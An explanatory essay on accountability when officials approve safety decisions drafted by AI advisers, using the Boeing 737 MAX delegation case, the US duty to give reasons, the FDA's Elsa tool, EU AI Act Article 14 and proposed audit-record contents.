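Even without AI, people can use one organization's authority while being accountable to another. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees checked parts of the company's designs using the FAA's authority, while Boeing paid and managed them.

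There are good reasons for this system. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and Boeing's engineers know its designs best. But an employee who found a problem could delay an aircraft that the company's profits depended on.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. The FAA left much of the detailed review of MCAS to Boeing. The EDPS notes that Boeing expected pilots to handle situations the software could not, although they had too little training and information about the software. After false sensor readings, MCAS repeatedly forced down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

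The FAA had formally approved the aircraft, but Boeing held much of the knowledge behind that approval, and Boeing employees with delegated authority had made many of the detailed judgements. Early criticism blamed the flight crews, who had even less control over the design. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled FAA officials about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families. Prosecutors charged one of the two technical pilots with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

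A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and forbids their employers to interfere with that work. The law aimed to make the people who approve designs freer to judge them.

An official who signs an AI-written safety evaluation would be in much the same position as the FAA was when it relied on Boeing's employees. The official would have the authority, but much of the judgement would have come from the AI. Investigators could ask Boeing's employees what they had known and why they had accepted it. A language model can also produce an explanation, but it may not describe what led to the model's earlier advice.

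### A US regulator's duty to give reasons

US federal agencies have a legal duty to explain their decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not adequately explained its reasons. Courts generally judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision later with new ones.

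Chew and Hauke (2026) argue in *FDA's HALO Platform And Elsa 4.0* that if a drug reviewer relies on a concern flagged by the AI tool Elsa, the FDA should keep both Elsa's output and the reviewer's reasons for relying on it.

Suppose a reviewer refuses to approve a drug because Elsa's output contains a false finding that it damages the liver. If the file contains only a memo about "insufficient safety data", the agency's actual reason is missing and the company cannot challenge the error. Writing "Elsa flagged the drug" would be no better, because it does not explain why the evidence is insufficient.

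Chew and Hauke write for drug companies, which benefit from a fuller record. An agency might reply that an AI draft is like a colleague's draft, which it can often keep out of the official record. It is unclear how far courts will accept that comparison. The Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies, so a manufacturer's duty to explain a concession comes instead from its contracts, its quality rules and the regulations for its industry.

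### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. This answers part of Green's criticism, because the supplier has to make oversight possible rather than just tell users to be careful.

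The rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring some older systems into line, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

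It is less clear whether Article 14 will reach software that advises approvers. The table gives a likely reading for four examples.

| Software | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Concession adviser for aircraft parts | Probably not. It is a tool in the factory, not part of the aircraft, and the Act leaves the detailed rules for AI in aircraft to aviation law |
| Permit adviser at a gas or electricity supplier | Possibly, if it counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure |
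| Permit adviser at a chemical plant | Probably not, because chemical plants are not on the list of critical infrastructure |
| Software that helps a regulator review new drugs | Probably not, because drug approval is not among the listed uses |

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the critical infrastructure in Annex III consists of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a permit adviser at a gas supplier is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". The 2026 regulation defines this as a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency or user assistance does not qualify. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes this change as helpful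 to businesses because it narrows the high-risk category.

If a permit adviser is supposed to warn about missing gas tests, its purpose is at least partly to prevent explosions, even though its supplier might present it as a way to save supervisors time. The supplier could also argue that a failure would endanger nobody because a supervisor still makes the decision, but that assumes the supervisor would catch the mistake.

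In non-binding draft guidelines, the European Commission advises that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude high-risk uses if the rest of the marketing promotes them. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk permit adviser may also take on a provider's legal duties, including the duty to make oversight possible.

The EDPS offers a useful principle for software outside these rules. If people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. For a concession adviser, the organisation would test how often engineers catch its mistakes before relying on their signatures.

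### What the record should contain

To hold the right people to account, investigators need to reconstruct what the approver saw and thought. The table shows a record for a bracket that an engineer accepted against the software's advice.

| Entry | Example | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The advice | "Scrap, 60 percent", with the full text and the time it appeared | Whether the advice was right, and whether it came before the engineer's decision |
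| The model version | Version 3.2, with its instructions and search settings | Whether anyone had tested this version on similar brackets |
| The sources shown | Two earlier concessions and a page of the repair manual, as the engineer saw them | Whether the engineer could have noticed that a precedent did not apply |
| The approver's own reasons | "Hole is 11 mm from the edge and the manual requires 10. Stress calculation attached." | Whether the engineer judged the bracket independently |
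| Any override | "Rejected advice to scrap. Both precedents carried twice the load." | Why the engineer disagreed, and whether the reason was sound |

The organisation has to save the AI's original advice, because asking the same question later may produce a different answer. Turow reports that FDA officials have described a way to connect AI models to the agency's data while keeping an audit trail. Such a trail can show which documents the software retrieved, but not whether the reviewer read them or found them convincing.

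The approver's reasons are the hardest part of the record to get right. "I agree with the system" shows only that the approver accepted the advice. If the software drafts the reasons, the record should keep the draft and mark what the approver changed. Approvers should be able to write "I could not check this" without having to approve the request.

The record can become another way of blaming the approver if it covers only what the approver did. A supervisor who spent two minutes on a permit for work that killed someone looks negligent if the log shows nothing else, but less so if it also shows that managers had assigned 60 permits to that shift and turned down a request for a second supervisor.
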